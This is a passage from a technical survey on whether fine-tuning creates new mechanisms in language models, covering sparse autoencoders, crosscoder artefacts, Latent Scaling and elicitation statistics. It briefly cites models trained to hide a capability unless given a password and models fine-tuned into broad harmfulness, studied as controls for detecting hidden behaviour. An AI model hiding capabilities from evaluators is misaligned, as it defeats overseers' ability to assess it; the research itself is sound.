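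A mismatch between the dictionary and the model sometimes causes little error. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tested how well dictionaries made for the base version of Gemma reconstruct the chat model's refusal direction. The dictionaries captured most of it, with a cosine similarity of 0.86 between the reconstruction and the original direction. Training the dictionaries further on chat text raised this to 0.98. But the test used all the latents together, so it does not show that any single latent represented refusal.

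### Would a bigger dictionary solve the problem?

Doubling the size of a dictionary may not double the number of concepts it covers, because some concepts vary in several dimensions and may need more than one latent. Michaud and colleagues trained small dictionaries on points around a circle and found that extra latents kept reducing the loss, with each latent covering a shorter arc. A dictionary might use many latents on common concepts in this way and have few left for rare ones.

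Their model makes the trade-off precise. Rank the concepts by frequency, and let the frequency of the i-th be proportional to i^−(1+a). Let the loss on a concept that has n latents be proportional to n^−b. A large a means that frequencies fall quickly down the ranking, and a small b means that a concept can absorb many latents before they stop being useful. In the best allocation, one more latent would reduce the loss equally wherever it went, which gives

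latents for concept i ∝ i^−γ, where γ = (1 + a)/(1 + b)

If b is above a, then γ is below 1, and the number of concepts found grows in proportion to the number of latents N. If b is below a, the most common concepts take most of the latents, and

concepts found ∝ N^((1+b)/(1+a))

With a = 0.5 and b = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary ten times as large finds only five times as many concepts. In one simulation, a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million concepts because a single concept could absorb latents in this way.

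Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real dictionaries are in this regime. Dictionaries trained on hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions gave a b of about 0.05, which is low enough to put a dictionary in this regime. But when the concept's strength also varied, which they consider more realistic, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension. Their estimates of a are speculative. They infer values of 0.5 to 0.7 from how often latents fire in existing dictionaries, but the slopes they report, between −0.57 and −0.74, would give a negative value of a under their formula.

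The threshold in Claude 3 Sonnet doesn't show which regime applies either. Under the scaling model, the threshold frequency falls as N^−(1+b) in the bad regime and N^−(1+a) in the good one. If a and b are small, both rates are close to the 1/N that Templeton and colleagues observed.

### Two dictionaries of the same model

Two training runs can produce different dictionaries even with the same model, text and number of latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random seed, which sets the initial weights. They paired the latents of two dictionaries as closely as possible and counted a pair as shared if their encoder vectors and their decoder vectors each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 30% of latents were shared between dictionaries of 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, compared with 42%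 for smaller dictionaries trained on a Pythia model. Across nine seeds, about 35% of the Pythia latents appeared in only one dictionary.

Many of the unshared latents were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and an automated test rated that description as accurate. This latent had an alignment of only 0.10 with its partner in the other dictionary.

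These figures give a baseline for comparing a base model with its post-trained version. If 70% of the post-trained model's latents have no counterpart in the base model's dictionary, a difference in seed alone may explain it. Training a second dictionary on the same model with a different seed shows how many latents would look new without any fine-tuning. Crosscoders avoid the matching step by training one dictionary on both models, but they introduce their own artefacts.

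Two dictionaries can have different latents and still capture the same information. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries on GPT-2 with different seeds. About half of the latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. These unstable latents fired less often than the stable ones, and removing them did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. Together, though, the unstable latents occupied nearly the same subspace in every run.

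A synthetic experiment shows how this can happen. Gerasimov and colleagues generated activations in 32 dimensions from 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The dictionaries recovered the other 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but latents for the 20 in the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing with another seed. Many different sets of directions can describe the same plane, and each run learned a different set.

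Gerasimov and colleagues note that this may not explain every unstable latent in a real model. Still, a researcher can check for it before calling a latent new, by testing whether several latents in the base model's dictionary together reproduce its direction.

Agreement between seeds also depends on the type of dictionary. In tests on a Pythia model, *Beyond SAEs* (2026) scored it at 0.82 for standard dictionaries, 0.78 for TopK and 0.51 for a type that selects its latents one after another. The last type had the most accurate reconstructions, so reconstruction accuracy is a poor guide to whether another run would produce the same latents.

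### Concepts coded by several latents

A dictionary can also represent a concept through a combination of latents. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, a latent for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City. A search for a New York City latent would find nothing, although the reconstructed activations contain the information.

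*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to search for combinations of latents in vision models. If one latent responds to stripes and another to a bird's belly, neither alone matches "striped belly" well. The procedure starts with the latent that best matches the human labels for a concept, sets aside the images that this latent accounts for, and looks for the latent that best matches the rest. It repeats this until adding another latent no longer improves the overall match. Groups chosen this way consistently matched the labels better than single latents did.

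This wider search also finds more chance matches, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the score it gets with an untrained dictionary. A reuse claim based on a group of latents in the base model needs the same correction.

How often concepts need several latents seems to depend on the type of dictionary. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) tested 15 concepts in image and text data. In standard dictionaries, a group of latents gave the best match for 13 of them. But across both types of dictionary, a single TopK latent gave the best match for 12 of the 15. Combinations are also hard to interpret. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) changed the meaning of sentences in controlled ways and found that the set of active latents did not change in step with the meaning, so one can't assume that each latent contributes a separate piece of the concept.

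### When a missing latent is informative

A missing latent is much better evidence of a missing concept if both dictionaries are of the same type and size and were trained on the same text, and if the concept is well above the frequency threshold. Templeton and colleagues found that chemical elements mentioned often in the text almost always had latents. If a concept is 100 times more frequent than the threshold and the base model's dictionary has no latent for it, rarity is not a plausible explanation. The concept could still be weak in the base model or split across several latents.

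Training dictionaries with several seeds per model helps rule out initialisation as the reason a latent is missing, but it doesn't help when the concept is too rare for the dictionary to learn. The web-text dictionary in the example would probably lack the latent with any seed.

Researchers also need to know the dictionary's recall, the share of concepts known to be present that have a latent. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) measured recall on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions, some much more frequent than others. Each dictionary had 3,200 latents, enough for every direction. All four types of dictionary explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, usually considered a good reconstruction, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were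 among the most frequent.

With a recall of 9%, a missing latent would raise the probability that the concept is absent from 0.30 to 0.32. With a recall of 43%, it would raise it to 0.43. These figures may not carry over to real models, whose concepts are unlikely to be random directions, but they show that we can't infer recall from reconstruction quality.

Recall can be misleading here if it is averaged over latents, because a claim that a concept is missing requires an average over concepts. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger artificial test with 16,384 known directions. They recommend dictionaries of 4,096 latents because they expect real dictionaries to be smaller than the number of concepts in a model. To compute recall, they pair each latent with the direction it matches best, measure how often the latent fires when that direction is present, and average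 over latents. This average leaves out every direction that no latent matches, which is at least three quarters of them at the recommended size.

In a real base model, the positive controls could be a few dozen concepts that probes or the model's answers show it has. These concepts should be about as frequent in the dictionary's training text as the concept in question and, if possible, about as strong in the activations.

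A researcher who already knows which concept to look for can train a probe for it directly on the base model's activations. A probe learns from labelled examples, so the concept doesn't have to be common enough to get its own latent. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, probes were better than latents at recognising whether a question is answerable when the test questions came from the same domain as the training questions.

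If a well-controlled probe finds the concept in the base model, the latent was missing because of a limitation of the dictionary. If the probe fails on the base model but succeeds on the post-trained model, and matched dictionaries from several seeds show the same difference, that is reasonable evidence that the base model lacks the representation. The probe provides most of that evidence. The dictionary is more useful earlier, for discovering concepts that nobody had thought to probe for.

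## Do features that a joint dictionary marks as new hold up?

A crosscoder trains a single dictionary on both models at once, which avoids the unreliable step of matching latents between two separate dictionaries. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues introduced the method in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024) and applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. Out of a million latents, between four and five thousand seemed to belong only to the fine-tuned model, and a similar number only to the base model. Lindsey and colleagues expected such latents to indicate features learned or forgotten in fine-tuning, but they could not readily interpret most of them.

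The way crosscoders are trained can make a latent look new to the fine-tuned model even when both models have the concept. This weakens the evidence for novelty, which otherwise looks better than a latent's absence from a separate dictionary, because the crosscoder was also trained on the base model's activations and the latent apparently didn't help reconstruct them.

### Two reconstructions from one set of latents

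Both models read the same text. At a chosen layer and token, the base model produces activations h_base and the chat model produces h_chat. The encoder takes both vectors and computes one level of activity f for each latent. Each latent has two directions, b for the base model and d for the chat model, and the crosscoder uses the same activities to reconstruct both sets of activations:

base reconstruction = c_base + f₁b₁ + f₂b₂ + …

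chat reconstruction = c_chat + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

These directions can have any length, and a longer one means that the latent contributes more to that model's reconstruction. In the original version, training minimises

loss = (squared error for base) + (squared error for chat) + λ × sum of f(‖b‖ + ‖d‖)

The last term is the L1 penalty, which charges each latent for its activity multiplied by the combined length of its two directions. After training, the researcher compares the two lengths:

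relative norm = ½ (1 + (‖d‖ − ‖b‖) / max(‖d‖, ‖b‖))

The relative norm is 0.5 if the base and chat directions are equally long and 1 if the base direction has zero length. Minder and colleagues call a latent "chat-only" if its relative norm is at least 0.9, "base-only" if it is at most 0.1, and "shared" if it is between 0.4 and 0.6. At 0.9, the base direction is still a fifth as long as the chat direction, so the label "chat-only" doesn't require the base model to lack the latent entirely.

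The L1 penalty adds the two lengths separately. One could instead join b and d into one long vector and penalize its length, √(‖b‖² + ‖d‖²). If d is already long, a small b then adds almost nothing to the penalty, so training does little to remove it. When the lengths are added, b raises the penalty in proportion to its own length, however long d is, so training cuts weak contributions to zero. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that the joined version does not produce exclusive latents. The clean separation into base-only, shared and chat-only latents therefore depends partly on the form of the penalty.

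### How the penalty erases a weak contribution

Suppose a latent is active at f = 1 and its concept has strength a in one model's activations. Training then chooses the length x of that model's direction to minimise

(a − x)² + 0.3x

The minimum is at x = a − 0.15, or at zero if a is below 0.15. If the concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model, its chat direction gets a length of 0.85 and its base direction gets a length of 0. The relative norm is then 1, as it would be if the base model did not represent the concept at all. The base model's version of the concept is left in the reconstruction error, the part of the activations that the dictionary does not explain. Minder and colleagues call this Complete Shrinkage.

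The penalty can also cause mislabeling when it shrinks a concept's base direction without erasing it. A base strength of 0.3 gives a base direction of length 0.15, which is less than a fifth of the chat direction's length of 0.85, so the latent counts as chat-only. Without the penalty, its relative norm would be 0.85, which is outside the chat-only range. In this example, any base strength up to 0.32 leads to the chat-only label.

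### One concept, two latents

A crosscoder can also mislabel a concept that is equally strong in both models. Suppose the concept has the same direction and a strength of 1 in each. One shared latent could reconstruct it in both models, with a penalty of λ(1 + 1), or two separate latents could reconstruct it, one in the chat model only and the other in the base model only, with a penalty of λ + λ. The reconstructions and penalties are the same, so the loss doesn't favour the shared latent. If training produces the pair, the dictionary has a "chat-only" latent for a concept that the base model represents just as strongly. Minder and colleagues call this Latent Decoupling.

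Training can favor a pair of latents, one per model, if the concept is active on partly different text in the two models. An accurate description would then need three latents: one for text where both models represent the concept, one for text where only the chat model does, and one for text where only the base model does. The pair achieves the same loss and leaves the third latent free for another concept.

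In a crosscoder trained with the L1 penalty on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of latents, one chat-only and one base-only, whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9.

### Measuring what the base model has

The remedy that Minder and colleagues propose, Latent Scaling, ignores the base direction that the crosscoder learned. It takes the latent's chat direction d and asks how large a multiple of it would best explain the base model's own activations. Across many tokens i, it finds the β that minimises

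sum over i of ‖β fᵢ d − h_base,i‖²

It then does the same for the chat model's activations and divides the base result by the chat result. A ratio near 0 suggests that the concept is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 suggests that it is equally present in both.

To find out what went wrong with a mislabelled latent, Minder and colleagues compute the ratio on two parts of the activations separately:

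- The error ratio uses what remains after subtracting the contributions of all the other latents. It is high after Complete Shrinkage, because the erased contribution is still sitting in the base model's remainder.
- The reconstruction ratio uses the crosscoder's reconstruction. It is high after Latent Decoupling, because other latents have put the concept into the base model's reconstruction.

A latent counts as "chat-specific" if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. These cutoffs are reasonable for finding the latents that differ most between the models, but lenient as tests of absence. In the example above, the concept with a base strength of 0.3 fails because its error ratio is 0.3. The concept with a base strength of 0.1 has an error ratio of 0.1 and passes, even though the base model has it and fine-tuning only made it ten times stronger. Anyone claiming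 that a latent is new would have to compare its ratio with that of random directions, or of concepts the base model could not have.

### How many chat-only labels survive

The L1 crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B was trained on middle-layer activations and had 73,728 latents. It labelled 3,176 of them chat-only. Of those, 2,132 (67%) had a ratio above 0.6, and only 13 had both ratios below 0.2.

Minder and colleagues then trained a second crosscoder with BatchTopK, which limits activity by ranking latents by f(‖b‖ + ‖d‖) and keeping only the highest-ranked ones, here an average of 100 per token. This replaces the penalty on length, so training no longer favors shrinking a useful base direction to zero. Splitting a concept between two latents also now has a disadvantage, because the pair takes up two of the 100 places and a shared latent takes up one.

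The BatchTopK crosscoder labelled only 134 latents chat-only, and just one of them had a ratio above 0.6. The same comparison on four more pairs of models gave similar results:

| Models compared | Labelled new with L1 | Share with a ratio above 0.6 | Labelled new with BatchTopK | Number with a ratio above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67% | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 13 |
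| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58% | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 96% | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, before and after further reinforcement learning | 59 | 98% | 0 | 0 |

In the last two rows, the earlier model had already been post-trained, so these rows concern what a further round of training added. They are still a reason for caution in claiming that reinforcement learning creates new features, because nearly all of the L1 crosscoder's candidate latents were artefacts.

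These results give little reason to trust a chat-only label from an L1 crosscoder without a further check. They also suggest that the BatchTopK label misses many good candidates. Among the 3,176 latents with the highest relative norm in the BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma, 301 had both ratios below 0.2. The chat-only group contained only 134 latents, so at least 167 of the 301 fell outside it.

Crosscoders may also have no latent for some concepts that really are new. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, for a total of 1.2, takes priority over one that reduces it by 1.0 in the chat model alone. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues describe the same competition under the L1 penalty, where a shared latent is penalized twice as much but brings twice the benefit. Because dictionary space is limited, a latent that serves only one model has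 to explain more to be included. They suggest that this is why the exclusive latents in their crosscoders fired about ten times as often as shared ones and often responded to unrelated things. When Minder and colleagues removed the bias toward shared latents by letting each model choose its active latents independently, they found more chat-only latents, but more of them suffered from Latent Decoupling, and the number of chat-specific latents did not increase.

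### Do the surviving latents matter to the chat model?

A latent could pass these checks and still not affect how the chat model behaves. To test this, Minder and colleagues built a hybrid of the two models. They took the base model's activations at the middle layer, added the contributions of a chosen set of latents along their chat directions, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then measured the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between the hybrid's predictions and the chat model's. If the chosen latents carry information that the chat model's later layers use, adding them should reduce the divergence.

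The test used 512 chat conversations. For each crosscoder, Minder and colleagues took 3,176 latents, ranked them by relative norm and compared the top half with the bottom half. For BatchTopK, adding the top half reduced the divergence over tokens 2 to 10 of the response by 50%, and adding the bottom half reduced it by 6%. For L1, the top half did no better than the bottom half, and sometimes worse. When they ranked the L1 latents by Latent Scaling instead, the best half did almost as well as the best half from BatchTopK. The L1 crosscoder had evidently learned some latents that matter, but the relative norm did not identify them.

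This is good evidence that the BatchTopK latents carry a difference between the models that affects the output, but weaker evidence that the base model lacked them. Adding a latent's full chat contribution would also reduce the divergence if the base model already had the concept at a tenth of the strength, because the hybrid would then amplify it.

The latents also miss much of the difference between the two models. When Minder and colleagues replaced the crosscoder's reconstruction of the base model with its reconstruction of the chat model, and kept the base model's reconstruction error, the divergence fell by 78% over the first nine tokens but by only 59% over full responses. When they instead kept the base model's reconstruction and added the chat model's error, the divergence over full responses fell by slightly more than 59%. The error therefore contains at least as much of what distinguishes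 the two models over a whole response as the dictionary does. A search through latents can't find anything in the error, so even a complete list of chat-only latents would leave out some of what changed.

Much of the difference that the latents do capture occurs at a few special tokens, which mark where each turn of a chat begins and ends. Of the chat-only latents, 40% fired mainly on these markers. Using the chat model's activations at the markers and the base model's everywhere else gave a divergence equal to, or slightly lower than, the one from adding the better half of the latents. The base model presumably had little chance to learn what the markers mean. A latent that appears only in the chat model on these tokens might reflect a new mechanism or an old one that the markers now trigger.

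### An old latent in a new place

Minder and colleagues say their method cannot distinguish a new latent from an existing one that now activates on different inputs. This is probably the most important limitation for novelty claims, because the second case is reuse of a latent the base model already had.

The formula for Latent Scaling shows why. Its solution is

β = (sum of fᵢ × (d · hᵢ)) / (‖d‖² × sum of fᵢ²)

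Tokens where the latent is inactive contribute nothing to either sum, because f is zero there. Latent Scaling therefore can't detect whether the base model uses the same direction on other text. The ratio also doesn't distinguish strength from frequency. Suppose the concept has strength 1 in the chat model whenever the latent is active. The base model would get a ratio of 0.1 if it represented the concept at a tenth of the strength on all of those tokens, or at full strength on a tenth of them.

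The 109 matching pairs in the L1 crosscoder include cases like this. In about 60% of the pairs, the chat-only latent and the base-only latent were strongly active in mostly different contexts, and in some pairs the two almost never overlapped. Minder and colleagues conclude that the two models encode some concepts in the same way but use them differently.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial activations. They simulated two models that shared every concept and varied how often each concept was active in both at once. The crosscoder represented the concepts that rarely coincided as exclusive, in both models. As an example, they suggest that a base model might have a feature that is active while an assistant is refusing, and the fine-tuned model might have a similar feature that also depends on what the user asked for. A crosscoder could then report a base-only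 refusal latent and a chat-only refusal latent, even though fine-tuning had only changed what activates the feature.

Latent 70149, one of the BatchTopK latents for Gemma, is active on requests for harmful instructions and inactive on some other objectionable remarks, such as an insult to French people. When Minder and colleagues added it to the chat model's activations on the question "How do I make cheese?", the model began by declining to give instructions. The crosscoder results support the claim that at the middle layer, on the tokens where this latent is active, the base model's activations contain little of the latent's direction. They don't establish that chat training created a detector for harmful requests, because the base model might use the direction elsewhere, for instance in the middle of a written refusal.

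The base model might also represent harmful requests along a different direction. Latent Scaling only measures how much of the chat direction is present, so a base representation at right angles to that direction would get a ratio of about zero. This is realistic because representations can rotate during fine-tuning.

Fairly simple follow-up experiments seem able to fill both gaps. A researcher could measure how far the base model's activations extend along the chat direction on a broad sample of text, including text where the latent is inactive, and read the passages with the highest values. If those passages share a theme, the base model already uses the direction for something. A probe for harmful requests could find that information along whatever direction the base model uses.

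### Latents that belong to one model by design

Ordinary crosscoders favour shared latents. To counter this, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, use a Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, which reserves some latents for model A, some for model B and some for both before training. A latent reserved for model A has a direction in model B that stays fixed at length zero throughout training.

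A test of the dedicated design used artificial activations built from 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of two simulated models. A random linear transformation and a shift, applied to model B's concept directions, imitated a difference in architecture. The dedicated design recovered more of the 102 exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder did, especially when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts. But it also generally produced more false positives. Some of its reserved latents represented concepts that both models had, and others matched no concept.

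Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good trade-off for safety audits, where missing a dangerous feature is worse than investigating a harmless one. They recommend the method as a first screening before other tests, and note that most of the latents it marks as exclusive don't correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour. For a novelty claim, a false positive is worse than a miss, because it means mistaking a shared concept for a new one.

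These latents have a length of zero in model B by design, whether or not model B has the concept, so the zero is not evidence that the concept is absent. The largest dictionaries had 131,072 latents and reserved 5% of them, about 6,554, for each model. A dictionary of this kind trained on two identical copies of one model would still have about 6,554 latents with a length of zero in the second copy.

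A concept in the reserved group is somewhat more likely to be exclusive to one model, because training could have put it in the shared group, where it would reduce the error in both models. But the false positives in the artificial test show that training sometimes puts shared concepts in the reserved group. The same concept can also have latents in both models' reserved groups, which is another case of Latent Decoupling.

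A comparison of two chat models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, illustrates how much depends on the crosscoder's design. The dedicated crosscoder, which sets the Llama direction of Qwen's reserved latents to exactly zero, found one that made Qwen's answers follow the Chinese government's line on subjects such as Tiananmen Square. An ordinary crosscoder trained on the same two models found a similar latent, but with a less extreme relative norm. Even the 500 latents that leaned most towards Llama in the ordinary crosscoder had an average relative norm of 0.89 on Jiralerspong and Bricken's scale, which divides one length by the sum of both, so their Qwen directions were typically about an eighth as long as their Llama directions.

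To check exclusivity without relying on the crosscoder, Jiralerspong and Bricken devised an exclusivity score. They trained a linear map to predict one model's activations from the other's, and used it to translate a latent's direction from model A into model B. They then steered model A with the original direction and model B with the translated one, on the same generic prompts, and had Claude Opus 4.1 rate how similar the resulting behaviour was from 1 to 5. The score is 6 minus that rating, so a score of 5 means the effect did not transfer at all. Among latents that were interpretable and had a clear steering effect, those in the reserved groups scored 5 more often than the most one-sided latents of the ordinary crosscoder, many of which scored 1.

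This is a better test than the relative norm because either result was possible and it allows the two models to use different directions. But a score of 5 is a null result, which could mean the translation failed. The map is trained to predict activations accurately on average, so it might be inaccurate for rare concepts. One could estimate how often this happens by scoring rare concepts that both models are known to have.

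Jiralerspong and Bricken use "exclusive" to describe a representation, not a conceptual ability. Finding the latent only in Qwen therefore implies that Llama has no direct linear counterpart to that direction, but Llama may still have a concept of the Chinese government's positions. The results also varied between training runs. The broad latent appeared in all five dedicated crosscoders, but one for American exceptionalism in Llama appeared in four, and some narrower ones appeared in only two or three.

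The design may be least suited to comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version. In preliminary experiments on such pairs, Jiralerspong and Bricken ran into "mirror features", a problem they trace to earlier work, including that of Mishra-Sharma and colleagues. That work found almost equal numbers of latents exclusive to the base model and to the fine-tuned one, and the interpretable ones were active in similar contexts. A latent exclusive to the fine-tuned model is a poor candidate for a new feature if it has a counterpart among the latents exclusive to the base model.

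### A test on models with known changes

Researchers rarely know exactly what fine-tuning changed, so it is hard to say how often a crosscoder is right. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) used ten models that other researchers had fine-tuned to have one peculiarity each. Two had learned a false fact, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F. One gave hints about a secret word without revealing it. Another expressed a liking for cats after training on sequences of numbers. The other six had become broadly harmful after training on bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports.

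Such narrow training changes the activations very little, so an ordinary crosscoder gains almost nothing by giving the change a latent. The Delta-Crosscoder adds a term to the loss for the difference between the two models:

delta loss = ‖(h_tuned − h_original) − sum of f(d − b)‖²

The sum includes only the 80% of latents that are not reserved as shared, so these latents must account for the difference. Some of the training data consists of prompts with responses from one of the two models, which makes the effects of fine-tuning more prominent.

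Kassem and colleagues examined the three latents with the highest relative norm for each model. They counted a success if at least one of them both changed the model's behaviour in the expected way when added or subtracted and was activated most strongly by text that fitted what the model was known to have been trained on. The Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models. The best of the older designs they tried, the Designated Shared Features crosscoder of Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, succeeded on six. It forces a small set of latents to have the same direction in both models and penalises their activity less.

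Training a Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B provided the negative control that dedicated crosscoders need. The relative norms of the non-shared latents all lay between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means that a latent's decoder vectors for the two copies have equal length, and no latent passed the other tests. The method therefore does not seem to find differences where there are none.

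Ten models are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, and six of them are closely related. More importantly, the success rate measures how often the method finds what fine-tuning changed. A claim that a mechanism is new depends instead on how often the method detects a mechanism that the original model already had, which these experiments were not designed to measure.

They do suggest that fine-tuning reused what was already in the original models. In one experiment without the fine-tuning data, the most extreme latent had a relative norm of about 0.525, so its direction in the original model was about nine-tenths as long as in the fine-tuned one. A latent's two directions were usually far from parallel, with cosine similarities centred on 0.2, so similar lengths don't mean that the representation was unchanged. But a latent can clearly be the best marker of what fine-tuning did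 and still be far from absent in the original model.

Kassem and colleagues also added the latents they found to the original models, several of which were already instruction-tuned chat models. The model that had correctly rejected the false baking advice now endorsed it, and models that had given harmless answers gave harmful ones. For the harmful behaviour, they infer that the original model already had a normally inactive capability. The experiment shows at least that the later layers of the original model can turn the added vector into the behaviour, but not that the original model would ever produce such a vector itself.

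## If the base model cannot be prompted into the behaviour, is the mechanism missing?

The mechanism may still be present. A base model that never refuses harmful requests, for example, may have a complete refusal mechanism that the researcher's prompts don't trigger or whose effect on the output is too weak. Trying to bring out such behaviour is called elicitation. Researchers can use better prompts, then more samples, then light training. Each method can reveal mechanisms that the previous one would miss, but the later methods carry more risk that the researcher has supplied part of the mechanism.

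### Failures of format

A chat model receives requests in a template whose special markers appear rarely or never in many base models' training data. Without the template, a base model may treat a request as part of a forum thread or a scene in a novel, where "I" and "you" could refer to any character. A base model may therefore fail a test in chat format because of the format, even if it has the mechanism. This matters especially for questions about the model itself, such as whether it detects a concept that researchers have injected into its activations.

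A fair comparison puts both models in one format that a base model can follow. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) did this with seven base models and their post-trained versions. The models labelled whether a concept applied to a text, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. Every model saw the same plain-text prompt, with six worked examples followed by the new case. Models were scored on how well their labels agreed with the consensus of other, post-trained models.

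The base models followed the answer format, putting at least 99% of their next-token probability on YES or NO. On concepts where agreement keeps improving as models become more capable, the post-trained versions scored about 0.035 higher on average, a small gap given that the most capable models in the main study typically scored between 0.5 and 0.6. On concepts where agreement levels off, the gap was 0.008, indistinguishable from zero. In the largest pair, Qwen2.5-32B, the base model scored slightly higher than the post-trained one on every group of concepts.

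The design could bias the gap in either direction. Taking the consensus from post-trained models favours models with similar training. But the averages leave out concepts on which a base model's labels were unusable, for instance because it gave every text the same label. For Gemma 3 12B, that was about half the concepts. The new format also changed the post-trained models' labels about as much as switching to a neighbouring model did, so comparing a chat model in its template with a base model in plain text would mix the effect of format with the effect of training.

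Worked examples can induce the behaviour being tested as well as set the format. To make a base model act as an assistant, a researcher can write a short transcript in which an assistant answers several users, then add a new request and let the model continue. If the assistant in the transcript refuses three harmful requests, the model may well refuse the fourth. It may also refuse a request for a cake recipe, because it is continuing the pattern of refusals. The transcript should therefore include harmless requests that the assistant answers, and the test should use kinds of harm that don't appear in the transcript.

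Even then, the model may have inferred the rule "refuse if harmful" from the examples. This would show that it represents harm and can connect it to refusing when given examples, but not that it connects the two without them. Spangher and colleagues avoided this problem by taking their six examples from three mechanical rules that appear nowhere in the test, so the examples conveyed the format but nothing about the concepts.

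If prompting fails, the researcher can conclude only that these prompts did not make the behaviour likely. To say more, the researcher needs to know the prompts' sensitivity, meaning how often they bring out a capability that the model has. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained models to hide a capability unless the prompt contains a password. Such models could serve as positive controls. A researcher can leave out the password, try the prompts on such a model, and count how often they fail to bring out the capability. These controls are imperfect, because a capability deliberately hidden through training may be harder to bring out than one that only lacks a cue.

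### Reading probabilities directly

A sampled answer shows only one of the outputs a model could produce, but with open weights a researcher can read the model's probabilities directly. Suppose a base model gives a 2% probability to the token that would begin a refusal. Twenty samples would contain no refusal about two-thirds of the time, while a single forward pass would show the 2%.

The researcher can then compare the probability of a refusal across prompts. If it is 2% after harmful requests and 0.02% after similar harmless ones, the harm signal probably has some influence on refusing, even if the model never refuses in practice. This method covers only the refusal wordings the researcher thinks to check, so it can underestimate how often the model would refuse. It would also miss a refusal that comes after a paragraph of hesitation.

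Common sampling settings make rare behaviour even harder to see. Nucleus sampling at 0.95 keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a total probability of 95%. If other tokens make up that 95%, the refusal token never appears, however many samples the researcher draws. A low temperature has a milder effect, making unlikely tokens rarer. At a temperature of 0.6, a token with a probability of 1% competing with one at 90% would appear in only about 0.06% of samples. A failure to observe the behaviour therefore applies only to the model under the sampling settings used.

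### What zero successes rule out

If a model shows the behaviour with probability p on each try, the chance of seeing none in n independent tries is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

so zero successes in n tries show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 3/n. Zero in 20 tries leaves open anything up to 14%, and zero in 1,000 leaves open anything up to 0.3%.

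Post-training can amplify a behaviour that the base model shows only 0.3% of the time. In the earlier example based on Li and Liu's formula, reinforcement learning added 10 to the log-odds of refusing. Training of that strength would raise a refusal rate of 0.3% to more than 98%, and even a rate of 0.0045% to 50%. To rule out that training produced a 50% refusal rate just by amplifying existing behaviour, a researcher would need about 66,000 samples from the base model without a single refusal.

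The bound also depends on how the samples are spread over prompts. A thousand samples from one prompt bound the refusal rate on that prompt, while one sample from each of a thousand prompts bounds only the average rate. In the second case, the model could still refuse every time on a type of prompt that makes up 0.3% of the collection they were drawn from.

### Does reinforcement learning go beyond the base model?

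Repeated sampling is central to a dispute about whether reinforcement learning teaches reasoning models to solve new problems or only makes them more reliable on problems they could already solve. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model writes out its reasoning and an automatic checker rewards correct final answers.

The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct, averaged over problems. Researchers estimate it by generating n attempts, where n is at least k, and counting the number c that are correct:

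pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, so the fraction is the chance that k randomly chosen attempts are all incorrect.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after this training on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models were better on a single attempt, but the original models usually caught up and overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. In another experiment, Yue and colleagues followed a 7-billion-parameter base model, Qwen2.5-7B, through training on competition problems:

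| Model | Competition problems, pass@1 | Competition problems, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| After 150 training steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| After 450 training steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

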